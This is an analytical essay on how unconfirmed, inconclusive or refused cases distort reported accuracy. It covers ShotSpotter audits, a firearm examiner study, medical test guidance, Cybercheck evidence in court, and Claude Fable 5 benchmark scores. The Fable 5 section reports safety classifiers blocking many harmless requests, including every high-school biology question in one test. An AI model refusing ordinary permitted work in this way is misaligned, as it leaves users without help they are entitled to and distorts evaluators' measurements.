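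However, the auditors worked only from the company's count of alerts, the errors that clients had reported, and the company's own rulings on whether each was really an error. They did not listen to recordings or investigate alerts that nobody had disputed. The main figure even includes about 12,000 alerts to clients from whom the company expected no feedback, such as pilot programmes. (Leaving these out lowers the accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.)

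The auditors recognized that some clients might report too few errors, so they ran two tests. In the first, they removed the 10% of clients that reported least. In the second, they kept those clients but assumed they had reported as often as the client at the 10th percentile, and counted every added report as a false alert. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each test. A few silent clients therefore can't explain the high rate, but under-reporting by nearly all clients still could, because both tests treat the other 90% of clients' reports as complete.

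Campaign Zero objected that Chicago had reported no false positives over six months in 2021. SoundThinking called the criticism "Not true" but did not dispute that detail. It argued instead that police have a financial reason to report errors, because they pay lower fees if accuracy drops below 90%. That argument is reasonable where the contract counts false alerts, but New York's contract does not count them.

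Edgeworth Economics also defended the company against a study by the MacArthur Justice Center, which had counted Chicago alerts that led to no police report of gun crime. Edgeworth's *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* calls it "baseless and misleading" to treat a missing police report as a measure of accuracy. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the 97% figure, which is based on treating a missing complaint as proof that the alert was right.

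### The New York audit

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, examined a contract on which the city had by then spent over $45 million. Since 2022 the contract has required a performance rate of 90% in each borough, which the parties calculate as

published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

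False alerts raise the company's rate, because the formula counts every published alert as a success. In January 2022 the system published 102 alerts in Manhattan and failed to report 20 shootings, for a rate of 84%. Another 78 alerts, all of them false, would have raised the rate to 90%. The formula does penalize the company for missed shootings. Manhattan fell short in eight months of 2022, and the auditors verified that the city had deducted credits for two quarters of that year.

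To find out what happened after alerts, the auditors used the police department's own tracking spreadsheet. In it, an alert counts as a confirmed shooting if officers find evidence such as a gun, shell casings, video, a witness or a victim, or if someone reports the shooting to 911. The auditors began with July 2022, the month with the lowest performance rate, and September 2022, the most recent month available. Officers had confirmed 20% of alerts in July and 17% in September. Because these shares were so low, the auditors added January to June 2023, when the monthly figures ranged from 8% to 13%. The auditors did not choose the months at random, and they acknowledge that the results cannot be projected to other months.

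For June 2023 they published the full split:

| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

The 47 unfounded alerts are the most damaging figure for the company's claim, although the 771 unconfirmed alerts got more attention. The police themselves classified the 47 as false, and their share is ten times the advertised 0.5%. The figure covers only one month in one city, but it does not depend on how the unconfirmed alerts are interpreted.

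The audit made five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Police department's response |
|---|---|
| Do not renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation | Disagreed: losing the system might endanger the public, and an evaluation before renewal was not feasible |
| Develop standards that take account of unconfirmed alerts | Neither agreed nor disagreed: the evidence officers can recover limits what they can confirm, and the auditors had not proposed a standard |
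| Publish alerts, confirmation rates, misses, staff time and response times | Neither agreed nor disagreed: the numbers change as investigations proceed, and people unfamiliar with them could misinterpret them |
| Keep pressing the company where it misses the 90% target | Agreed |
| Pay invoices within 30 days | Agreed |

The department therefore agreed to enforce the existing formula but did not commit to measuring false alarms. Its complaint about the missing standard was fair, though. The auditors answered that the department should count confirmations that come later in an investigation, but that does not settle how to treat alerts that nobody resolves.

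Later that year, Brooklyn Defenders, a public defence organisation that wants the city to drop ShotSpotter, obtained the full tracking spreadsheet through a freedom of information request. It covers 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024, of which the police had confirmed 16.57%. The confirmation rate in the auditors' eight months was therefore close to the average. The lawyers also found that alerts rose by 200–250% around 4 July and by 175–375% around New Year's Eve, while the confirmation rate fell. Fireworks are the likely explanation, although some people also celebrate by firing guns.

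The spreadsheet labels confirmed alerts "TRUE" and all the others "FALSE". Brooklyn Defenders explain that "FALSE" means only that an alert was unconfirmed, but elsewhere they call the alerts "largely false", a claim the data cannot establish.

### Real shots that leave no evidence

SoundThinking's (2024) reply to the Comptroller is right on its central point that an unconfirmed alert is not a proven false alarm. Officers may find no casings after real gunfire because revolvers do not eject them, casings from a gun fired inside a car may stay there, and some shooters pick theirs up to avoid being traced. Most bullets hit nobody, wounded people sometimes leave, and witnesses may refuse to talk. Many alerts also come at night, when officers have little access to private cameras. An unconfirmed alert should be counted as neither a success nor an error, like a forensic examiner's inconclusive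 comparison.

The company attached recordings of alerts that the police had never confirmed, and argues that anyone can hear they are gunshots. If so, the recordings show that some unconfirmed alerts are real, but they can't show how many, because the company picked them.

SoundThinking's other argument is weaker. It maintains that 80–90% of gunfire goes unreported to 911, so the lack of a call is little evidence that an alert was false. But the Brookings Institution research it cites used ShotSpotter data. If many alerts are false, many of the "unreported" shootings never happened. When Campaign Zero raised this problem, the company answered that virtually every alert is a gunshot and cited its 97% accuracy rate, which is the figure the argument was meant to defend.

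Durham, North Carolina, offers a fairer comparison, because its police applied the same test of confirmation to ShotSpotter alerts and to calls from residents. Cook and Soliman (2024), in *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation*, studied a 12-month pilot covering three square miles:

| Source of the notification | Notifications | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 8.8% |
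| 911 only | 408 | 113 | 27.7% |
| Both | 214 | 96 | 44.9% |
| All ShotSpotter alerts | 1,039 | 169 | 16.3% |
| All 911 calls | 622 | 209 | 33.6% |

Officers could not confirm two-thirds of the 911 calls either, which supports the company, since few people would conclude that all those callers had imagined the shots. But officers confirmed calls without an alert three times as often as alerts without a call. If real gunfire is equally likely to leave evidence in both cases, at most 32% of the ShotSpotter-only alerts were real (8.8 ÷ 27.7). That assumption may well be unfair to the system, since shots that nobody phones about may also have fewer witnesses and do less damage. Cook and Soliman say they cannot estimate how frequent false positives were.

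The study could count misses among the most serious cases. Of 52 incidents in which someone was wounded or killed, residents reported 50 and ShotSpotter reported 26, or 50%. SoundThinking objects that the study mixes indoor and outdoor shootings, while its system covers only outdoor ones. This is a good objection to the 50% figure, but eight of the misses were failures of the equipment or the reviewers. Even if the other 18 all happened where the system could not be expected to detect them, it caught 26 of 34, or 76%. The 95% confidence interval is 60% to 88%, below the 90% the company guarantees in its contracts.

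The pilot also had benefits that accuracy rates don't measure. The 73 confirmed shootings that nobody reported to 911 would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the typical response became 74 seconds faster. The Duke Chronicle's *Duke study presented before ShotSpotter shutdown vote shows mixed results* (2024) reported that the city council nevertheless voted in March 2024 not to renew the contract.

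### San José's four columns

San José, California, requires its departments to report each year on the accuracy of technologies that collect personal information. The City of San José's *Annual Data Usage Report for Gunshot Detection Technology* (2024) covers a system from another company, Flock Safety, so its results say nothing about ShotSpotter's accuracy. The method is what matters here. A member of police staff listened to the recording of every alert and decided whether it was a gunshot, with "unknown" as a permitted answer:

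| 2023 | Gunshot | Gunshot, also reported another way | False | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February to 7 July | 61 | 6 | 42 | 20 | 129 |
| 8 July to 31 December | 111 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 141 |

At first, about a third of the system's alerts were false. The police took it down for recalibration, and false alerts fell to 6%. An overseer can see both the problem and the improvement in a single table, which New York's published figures did not make possible in nine years.

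The report enters "N/A" for missed gunshots, explaining that the detection range varies with time and place. It also states that the system once failed to detect a shot fired directly beneath a sensor. The confidence level required of sensors rose from 85% to 90%, so part of the improvement may have come from a stricter threshold that also caused more misses, which nobody counted.

### Bounds on the true precision

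Unresolved alerts do not make it impossible to say anything about precision. At one extreme every unresolved alert was false, and at the other every one was gunfire. The truth must lie between the two:

confirmed ÷ alerts ≤ precision ≤ (confirmed + unresolved) ÷ alerts

For New York in June 2023, that gives a range from 13% (122 ÷ 940) to 95% (893 ÷ 940). The same calculation works for the other cities, including Fayetteville, North Carolina. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) counted an alert there as confirmed if police records showed any evidence, witness, victim, arrest or report.

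| | Alerts | Confirmed | Found false | Unresolved | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | 122 | 47 | 771 | 13–95% |
| New York, 2015–2024 | 75,266 | about 12,470 | not separated | about 62,800 | 17–100% |
| Durham | 1,039 | 169 | not separated | 870 | 16–100% |
| Fayetteville | 975 | 320 | not separated | 655 | 33–100% |
| San José, before recalibration | 129 | 67 | 42 | 20 | 52–67% |
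| San José, after recalibration | 141 | 115 | 9 | 17 | 82–94% |

These ranges are not confidence intervals, and more alerts would not narrow them. Nine years of New York data give a wider range than one month does, because the spreadsheet's "FALSE" label mixes alerts that officers disproved with alerts they could not resolve. San José's ranges are narrow because somebody made a decision about most alerts, and they do not overlap, so the improvement holds up whatever the unknown sounds were. (All of this assumes that the decisions were right.)

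The lower bound also depends on how "confirmed" is defined. By the broad measure above, officers in Fayetteville confirmed 23.7% of alerts without a 911 call. Gettleman and Kendall found a matching entry in the city's public data on crimes against persons for 1.5% of them. Comparing confirmation rates between cities is therefore risky unless the rates use the same definition.

We can judge roughly where in the range the true precision lies by asking how often officers find evidence after a real shooting. If they find it half the time, New York's precision in June 2023 was about 26%. For precision to have been 90%, they would have to find it only about one time in seven. Both are possible, but an overseer who accepts the company's figure should realise that it requires officers to find evidence even less often than one time in seven.

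### Tests that would narrow the range

The easiest test is to draw unconfirmed alerts at random and have independent people listen to them. The New York police would need little help from the company, because all their personnel can already play short recordings of alerts through the department's own system. Suppose listeners judged 200 of 400 unconfirmed alerts to be gunfire and 150 to be something else, and were undecided on 50. Those results would narrow the range for precision in June 2023 from 13–95% to 54–64%, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The listening would take a few days, much less time than the 411 hours that officers spent on unconfirmed alerts that month.

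Listeners can misidentify the same sounds that the company's reviewers did, so the organisers should mix in recordings whose source they know and count the listeners' mistakes. They should also include a sample of sounds that the reviewers dismissed, which would reveal some missed gunshots.

Live firing would supply the known recordings and test the system itself. Police would fire real rounds into a bullet trap and set off fireworks, without telling the company the times or places in advance. This would measure the system's sensitivity and its false positive rate for fireworks. Estimating its precision on an ordinary night would still require the random sample.

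*SoundThinking’s Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article by the forensic science chief of the Cook County Public Defender's office, argues that the company has largely skipped validation testing and error rate analysis. In response, SoundThinking cites the Edgeworth audits and says its reviewers must detect gunfire with 99% accuracy to complete their training. This training requirement suggests that the company already has recordings with known answers. Published results on those recordings, including the number of recordings and the errors of each kind, would be better evidence than the 97% figure.

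Chicago can ask for such tests before it buys anything. More than two years after it stopped using ShotSpotter, the city is changing its plan for a gunshot detection trial, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

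## Inconclusive answers and refusals left out of the count

An unconfirmed gunshot alert can't be scored as right or wrong because officers couldn't find out what made the noise. In a controlled test, the organisers know the right answer, but a firearm examiner can call a comparison inconclusive and an AI model can refuse a question. Whoever calculates the error rate has to decide whether and how to count those cases, and that decision can change the rate far more than the errors do.

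### Three error rates from one test

Suppose an examiner makes 1,000 comparisons and gets 784 right and 16 wrong. The other 200 are inconclusive.

| Treatment of the 200 | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 16 ÷ 800 | 2.0% |
| Counted as correct | 16 ÷ 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Counted as wrong | 216 ÷ 1,000 | 21.6% |

Coverage is the share of cases answered, here 80%. Readers cannot tell from either of the two low rates that a fifth of the cases went unanswered.

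If the examiner becomes more cautious and calls another 200 comparisons inconclusive, including 12 of the 16 that would have been errors, coverage falls to 60%. The first rate drops to 0.7% and the second to 0.4%, while the third rises to 40.4%. Whether the examiner has improved depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, because avoiding 12 wrong answers meant giving up 188 right ones. That may be worthwhile in a murder trial. But if inconclusive answers count as correct, an examiner who calls every comparison inconclusive has an error rate of zero.

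### 173 firearm examiners

A gun leaves microscopic marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. Examiners compare these marks to judge whether two items were fired by the same gun. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, a 2022 critique, a US presidential advisory council said in 2016 that only "black-box" studies could establish whether such methods are valid. In a black-box study, researchers give examiners samples with known answers and record their conclusions, but not how they reached them.

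*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports a large study of this kind by the Ames Laboratory and the FBI. The FBI fired 49 handguns of three makes, and the researchers chose the guns and steel ammunition to make comparison hard. Most of the barrels and slides were made consecutively, so different guns could leave similar marks.

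The 173 participants were volunteers from outside the FBI. Each packet held 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases. Each set had one questioned item and two known items from a single gun. About a third of the sets were true matches. The staff who dealt with the participants did not know what was in the packets, and the researchers asked participants not to consult colleagues.

The examiners could answer "identification" (same gun), "elimination" (different gun) or one of three grades of inconclusive. Grade A leans towards the same gun, C leans towards a different one and B leans neither way. The first round, which measured accuracy, produced these counts:

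| | Identification | A | B | C | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 1,076 | 127 | 125 | 36 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Bullets, different guns | 20 | 268 | 848 | 745 | 961 | 2,842 |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1,056 | 177 | 140 | 22 | 25 | 1,420 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 26 | 177 | 637 | 620 | 1,375 | 2,835 |

When the bullets came from different guns, 65% of the answers were inconclusive. For cartridge cases the share was 51%.

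The study's abstract gives false positive rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, and false negative rates of 2.87% and 1.87%. These are estimates from a statistical model that lets each examiner have a different error rate, which was sensible, since 13 of the 173 examiners made 54 of the 112 errors. The simple division for bullets is 20 ÷ 2,842, or 0.70%. Inconclusive answers are in the denominator but never in the numerator, so they lower the error rate exactly as correct answers do. The other two treatments give very different results:

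| | Counted as correct | Dropped | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, bullets | 0.70% | 2.0% | 66% |
| False positives, cartridge cases | 0.92% | 1.9% | 51% |
| False negatives, bullets | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23% |
| False negatives, cartridge cases | 1.8% | 2.3% | 26% |

*Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) notes that error rates computed from fingerprint tests excluded all inconclusive responses. The FBI's firearm error rate includes them, so a court can't directly compare the two.

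### Concealed errors or proper caution

Critics object that the usual treatment of inconclusive answers rewards examiners for not answering. *The Neglected Error* (2024), an article on wrongful eliminations, reports that there is no consensus on whether an inconclusive is an error, so studies have calculated error rates inconsistently. It cites a 2022 commentary by Scurich, who argues that inconclusives are not "a pass" and that treating them as neutral biases the error rates. An examiner who would otherwise wrongly eliminate a bullet can call the comparison inconclusive, and no false negative is counted. The volunteers also knew they were being tested, so they could choose "inconclusive" as a safe answer whenever a comparison was hard.

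*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) suggests that high error rates in ballistics were part of the reason for a change in how inconclusive answers are treated. It also argues that researchers can't state an error rate for the whole discipline just because a study is blind, given who takes part and who fails to respond. The FBI study relied on volunteers, some of whom dropped out before looking at any packets because they were too busy.

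Examiners defend inconclusive answers on the grounds that marks vary from shot to shot with wear, dirt, corrosion and damage, and that a bullet sometimes carries too few to support any conclusion. Chumbley and colleagues regard "inconclusive" as the appropriate answer in such cases. Forcing a yes or no would produce guesses that no careful examiner would offer a court. Participants in the test also lacked things examiners normally have, such as the gun and some idea of the time between the shots, and many of their laboratories do not allow an elimination without them. One participant reported being "very hesitant to eliminate" an item despite being very confident that it came from a different gun.

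That remark helps both sides. The examiner was following a defensible rule, but had also formed an opinion that the answer "inconclusive" didn't convey.

The published counts can show whether this was common. If "inconclusive" meant only that the marks were poor, it should be about as frequent for bullets from the same gun as for bullets from different guns. This held for grade A, which examiners chose for 9.0% of same-gun comparisons and 9.4% of different-gun comparisons, but the figures for grade C were 2.6% and 26.2%. Examiners were therefore ten times as likely to answer C when the guns were different. The ratio for an elimination was just under twelve, so in this test a grade C inconclusive was nearly as strong a sign of a different gun as an elimination.

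This matters to a defendant because a jury that hears "inconclusive" will probably take it as no evidence either way, when it may be evidence that the bullet came from somebody else's gun. How strong that evidence is in casework is less certain, because examiners who have the gun may use the grades differently. I think the critics are right that inconclusives are not neutral, but the 66% error rate isn't a fair description of the examiners, because most of the answers it counts as wrong favored the correct conclusion or favored neither.

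The published method is the right one for judging the weight of an identification. That weight depends on how often examiners would link a bullet from another gun to the suspect's, so every bullet from another gun belongs in the denominator. Examiners made an identification in 76.6% of same-gun comparisons and 0.70% of different-gun comparisons, a likelihood ratio of about 109. But the 0.70% figure would badly mislead an overseer who wants to know how well examiners can tell guns apart, because examiners positively eliminated only a third of the bullets from different guns.

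Algorithms that compare marks or faces can also leave cases unanswered. An algorithm with one score threshold answers every case, but adding a second makes the scores between the two inconclusive. Moving the thresholds apart reduces the number of errors because the algorithm answers fewer cases. Face recognition software can also fail to answer by dropping a poor image. In the National Physical Laboratory's London and Cardiff test, the recognition rate was a share of all the volunteers' walks, so a dropped face counted as a miss. It is unclear whether makers of forensic comparison software generally report such cases more consistently than human examiners do.

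### Unclear results in medical tests

The same argument has arisen in medicine. In nonbinding 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA says that if a test's instructions allow any result other than positive or negative, the usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity don't directly apply, and discarding the unclear ("equivocal") results will probably bias the estimates. As one option, it suggests calculating everything twice, first counting the equivocal results as positive and then as negative. It warns that this may not suit every study and recommends consulting its statisticians.

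For the bullets in the firearm study, with an identification as the positive result, the two calculations are:

| Inconclusives added to | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications | 1,364 ÷ 1,405 = 97.1% | 961 ÷ 2,842 = 33.8% |
| Eliminations | 1,076 ÷ 1,405 = 76.6% | 2,822 ÷ 2,842 = 99.3% |

The study's low error rates correspond to the better figure from each row. A false negative rate of 2.9% goes with a sensitivity of 97.1%, and a false positive rate of 0.7% goes with a specificity of 99.3%. Both error rates are correct as rates of definite mistakes, but no yes-or-no rule for handling the inconclusives would produce both. Chumbley and colleagues later report the 76.6% and the 33.8% as sensitivity and specificity, and explain why the specificity is so low.

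Some medical researchers count every unclear result against the test. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, a page of advice on reporting studies, quotes an example in which researchers counted an indeterminate result as negative, and so as a miss, if the patient turned out to have appendicitis. This gives a worst-case figure, which is useful as long as readers know it is the worst case.

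The FDA also recommends reporting the number of ambiguous results separately for people with and without the condition. Applicants should account for every subject by stating how many they planned to test, how many they tested, how many they included in the final analysis and how many they left out.

### Refusals in the Claude Fable 5 scores

Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safety classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous content in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Testers who ran the model on benchmarks, standard sets of scored tasks, found that the classifiers blocked many harmless requests. A blocked request could end in a refusal or, if the tester had switched on a "fallback", go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without these safeguards, to the public.

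Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error message. Testing software may therefore mark it as a wrong answer. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, blended Fable 5's answers with those of Opus 4.8, which answered in its place on about 8% of the tasks. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index with 64.9. Vals AI, another tester, also led with blended scores at launch, and its results page, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), explained that refusals had been frequent. Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an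 article in the newsletter The Batch. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that it did the same for the successor in September, this time with Claude Opus 5 as an additional fallback.

| Model and test | Fallback answers included | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
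| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second or 94th depending on how refusals were handled. The gap between its two scores means that Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62% itself, and it was right on at least 89% of those. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the same test, so Fable 5's lower score of 55.56% reflects the classifiers' blocking much more than the model's knowledge. On the overall Vals Index, Fable 5's two scores were almost identical, and a reader who saw only those would conclude that refusals hardly mattered.

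Vals AI gives the counts needed for all three calculations on SRE Bench, a test named after site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). Of 262 tasks, 195 needed a fallback model. The percentages imply that 60 tasks succeeded in total and that Fable 5.1 completed 28 of them alone. The success rate is therefore 23% if all 60 successes count, 11% if only the 28 count, and 42% (28 of 67) if the 195 fallback tasks are dropped.

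Each of these scores measures something different. The 23% is what a customer gets with the fallback on, whichever model does the work. The 11% is what Fable 5.1 scores by itself, which matters to someone paying its higher price for that reason. The 42% is its success rate on only the tasks that the classifiers didn't block, which may be easier or harder than the rest. An overseer concerned about what the model could do if somebody got past the safeguards needs a fourth score, from the model without them.

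Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. It also reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% on its own. Anthropic notes under the main results table that Fable 5's scores include fallback. For ProgramBench, where the model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, Anthropic gives no separate Fable 5 score and explains that the cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task. It also reports excluding 34 of the 200 tasks for every model because the original programs did poorly on the hidden tests.

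Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those it handed over. The Batch reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the first group, 17.6% of the second and 22.0% overall, and refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rates imply that about 15% of the tasks were in the second group, which doesn't quite fit with the refusal rate. There may be a simple explanation, such as a different definition of a refusal, but readers can't find it without the number of tasks in each group. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, published no verified score, because Anthropic's policy of keeping prompts for 30 days would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

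Dropping refused tasks would be fairly harmless if the classifiers blocked them at random, but they don't. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43. These included all 15 in high-school biology and 11 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. An accuracy rate for the other 77 would say nothing about high-school biology and would lean heavily on mathematics and philosophy. (How often a model declines harmless requests is its over-refusal rate, which some laboratories report separately.)

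Refusals also change when a developer changes its classifiers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later brought it back with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the restored model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, roughly 10 points below the June result. Reports of scores that include refusals or fallback answers should therefore give the test date.

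Reports measure fallback in different units, so their figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's figure is under 5% of sessions, and Artificial Analysis counted about 8% of tasks in June. For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) instead gave about 4% of output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. The change from 8% to 4% doesn't show that fallback halved, because long and short tasks count equally in a share of tasks but very differently in a share of tokens.

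### Attempted, answered and excluded

Anyone who reports a success or error rate should also report how many cases they attempted, how many the system or examiner answered, and how many they excluded or left unanswered, with the reasons. For the bullet comparisons and SRE Bench, this takes two lines:

| | Attempted | Answered | Not answered | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet comparisons | 4,320 | 2,098 (49%) | 2,222 | 2,149 inconclusive; 73 unsuitable, unrecorded or unclear |
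| Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench | 262 | 67 (26%) | 195 | Needed a fallback model |

The unanswered cases also need to be split by the correct answer, where it is known, because an inconclusive answer on a matching bullet hides a different error from one on a non-matching bullet.

UK AISI's software records every fallback to another model, so testers can easily count them. But Anthropic's system reports which category of danger the classifier flagged only when the response ends in a refusal, not when a fallback model answers. Testers who want to publish the reasons for refusals therefore have to run the blocked tasks again with the fallback switched off.

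## A program's own confidence presented to courts as accuracy

Calculating an error rate requires knowing the right answers and counting the wrong ones. Some software instead calculates its own confidence percentage for each answer, and police and prosecutors have presented these percentages in court as measures of accuracy. In one Texas murder case, the figure was 97.25%. The software's founder has testified that the program keeps no record of how it calculates these figures.

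### Confidence, likelihood ratio and error rate

A program's confidence is its estimate of the probability that a particular answer is right. An error rate is the share of wrong answers in a test on cases with known answers. The two agree only if the program is well calibrated, meaning that about 97% of its answers given with 97% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels.

Suppose a program finds an email address for each suspect and then works out which wireless network the owner of that address was using. The network step succeeds 97% of the time, so the program prints 97% on every report. But half the addresses belong to someone other than the suspect. Out of 200 reports, 100 follow the wrong person and 97 of the other 100 give the right location, so the program is right 48.5% of the time. Nobody could find this problem from the reports alone. Somebody would have to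 run the program on people whose movements they already knew. The score might still be useful after such a test, because the police would know that a printed 97% means the location is right about half the time.

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the same evidence. For DNA it is usually

probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead

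A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as they would be otherwise. It doesn't mean the suspect is 99.9% certain to have contributed, because that also depends on the odds beforehand, as with a face recognition alert. If 10,000 people could equally well have left the DNA, the probability that it was the suspect is only about 9%. It reaches 99.9% only if the other evidence had already made the odds even.

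The likelihood ratio of 109 for firearm identifications came from counting examiners' answers in a test. DNA software uses a statistical model to calculate a new ratio for each sample, so a court also needs evidence that the model's ratios are right.

### Cybercheck

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, has sold its Cybercheck system to US police for as little as $309 a case, according to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024). The company says the system uses only public information. Cybercheck gathers a person's names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers into a "cyber profile", then reports which wireless networks the profile has "pinged", sometimes years earlier. Adam Mosher, the company's founder, has testified that more than 700 algorithms do this without human help. He said in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches.

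| Defendants | Claimed link to the scene | Stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sergio Cerna, Midland County, Texas | A wireless printer | 97.25% |
| Phillip Mendoza, Akron, Ohio | Two wireless devices | 93.13% |
| Deshawn Coleman and Eric Farrey Jr., Akron, Ohio | A Wi-Fi security camera | 98.2% |

The last figure comes from Mosher's testimony, as described in a defence filing. A 2024 NBC News investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found no explanation in the filing of how he calculated it. The defence's experts could not find the social media accounts cited in Cybercheck's report, and Cybercheck had attributed one email address to both defendants.

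An apparent typing error in the Mendoza case provided an accidental test of Cybercheck. The shooting, which killed a 20-month-old boy, took place on 2 August 2020, but according to Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, a police employee asked Cybercheck about 20 August. Cybercheck placed Mendoza's profile at the address on that day and reported 93.13% accuracy. It later produced a second report with the correct date and the same devices, time of day and accuracy. Global Intelligence told Wired that it stood by both reports because a profile can return to the same place on another day. But an identical visit 18 days later is hard to believe, and it seems more likely that neither the location nor the score depended on the date.

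At a murder trial in November 2022, Mosher also testified that Cybercheck had run about 2,900 location searches since January 2021 and that only one person had turned out to be somewhere else, which would be an accuracy of 99.97%. But if those searches had scores like the 97.25% in the Texas case, a well-calibrated program would have been wrong about 80 times. Either the scores were much too low or many errors went uncounted. The second seems more likely, since police run these searches because they don't know where the person was. If the company counted every location as correct until somebody disproved it, its figure has the same fault as ShotSpotter's 97%.

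Some customers did find errors. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation asked an email provider about an account in a Cybercheck report and learned that it had never existed. A detective in Aurora, Colorado, wrote that the system had linked a murder suspect to a router at a house, but that the resident of more than 20 years had never owned a router by that name. A Mississippi analyst called its suspects in a missing child case "completely false". Several of these complaints came after Mosher's testimony or have no clear date, so they don't disprove his count. Aurora's police found the reports "beneficial" in two of five cases. Cybercheck also correctly placed an abducted Illinois girl and her mother in Oregon, but the Illinois sergeant couldn't use that lead to get a search warrant because the report came without supporting evidence.

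### Missing records and a disputed peer review

Cybercheck doesn't keep the data behind its conclusions. Mosher told the Texas court that storing everything would take zettabytes, or trillions of gigabytes. He has also argued that a skilled investigator could find the same results in public sources. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company where Mosher took courses, disagreed after reviewing the reports with colleagues. Lee told Wired that to learn when a phone contacted a private network, an analyst would have to intercept the signal or have access to the device or the network's logs, none of which is public. Cybercheck's maker replied that outside analysts were "manually replicating" its findings, but it did not address Lee's point about the logs.

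Storage is a poor excuse for not calculating accuracy. The company could have kept the inputs to each score without archiving the web. It could also have tested the system on a few hundred volunteers who had recorded their own movements, and published its errors.

Mosher's accounts of independent review also conflict. He testified in two Akron cases that nobody had peer-reviewed the software, then testified in a third that the University of Saskatchewan had. When the judge ordered him to produce the study, he sent a 47-page document from 2019 that appeared to be a set of instructions. The university told NBC that it had a research contract with the company but had not written the document, and that the contracted research "was not peer-reviewed".

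In Colorado, Mosher told a judge that he had been an expert witness in two Canadian cases. Canadian prosecutors said he had testified in neither, and the Colorado prosecutors moved to drop their charges without publicly explaining why. An Ohio prosecutor attributed the discrepancy to something "lost in translation", and Global Intelligence later gave the same explanation. Neither episode measures the software's accuracy, but with no records and no published test, courts had little to rely on except Mosher's word.

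### How courts and prosecutors responded

In the Texas case, the defence asked for a Daubert hearing, at which a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury. By then, in January 2024, nobody could find the printer. The prosecutor, Lisa Borden, withdrew the report halfway through the hearing, before the defence could question Mosher. A jury convicted Cerna without the report. According to Wired, this was the only Daubert hearing that had been held on Cybercheck in the country.

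In Summit County, Ohio, which includes Akron, juries convicted two men of murder after trials in which the defence did not challenge Cybercheck. Once other lawyers demanded the software, trial judges began to exclude Cybercheck's reports, but an appeals court reversed two of those rulings in September 2024. Sutton (2024), in *State v. Carr*, held that exclusion was too severe a penalty for failing to hand over the software. The trial judge had given prosecutors 48 hours to produce software they did not have. The defence had never requested a Daubert hearing, and nobody had followed up on Mosher's statement that he had offered to spend days showing the software to experts in another case. A week later, Carr (2024), in *State v. Rankin*, reversed an exclusion because the trial judge had tried to reproduce the report's findings through Google searches, which were not evidence in the case.

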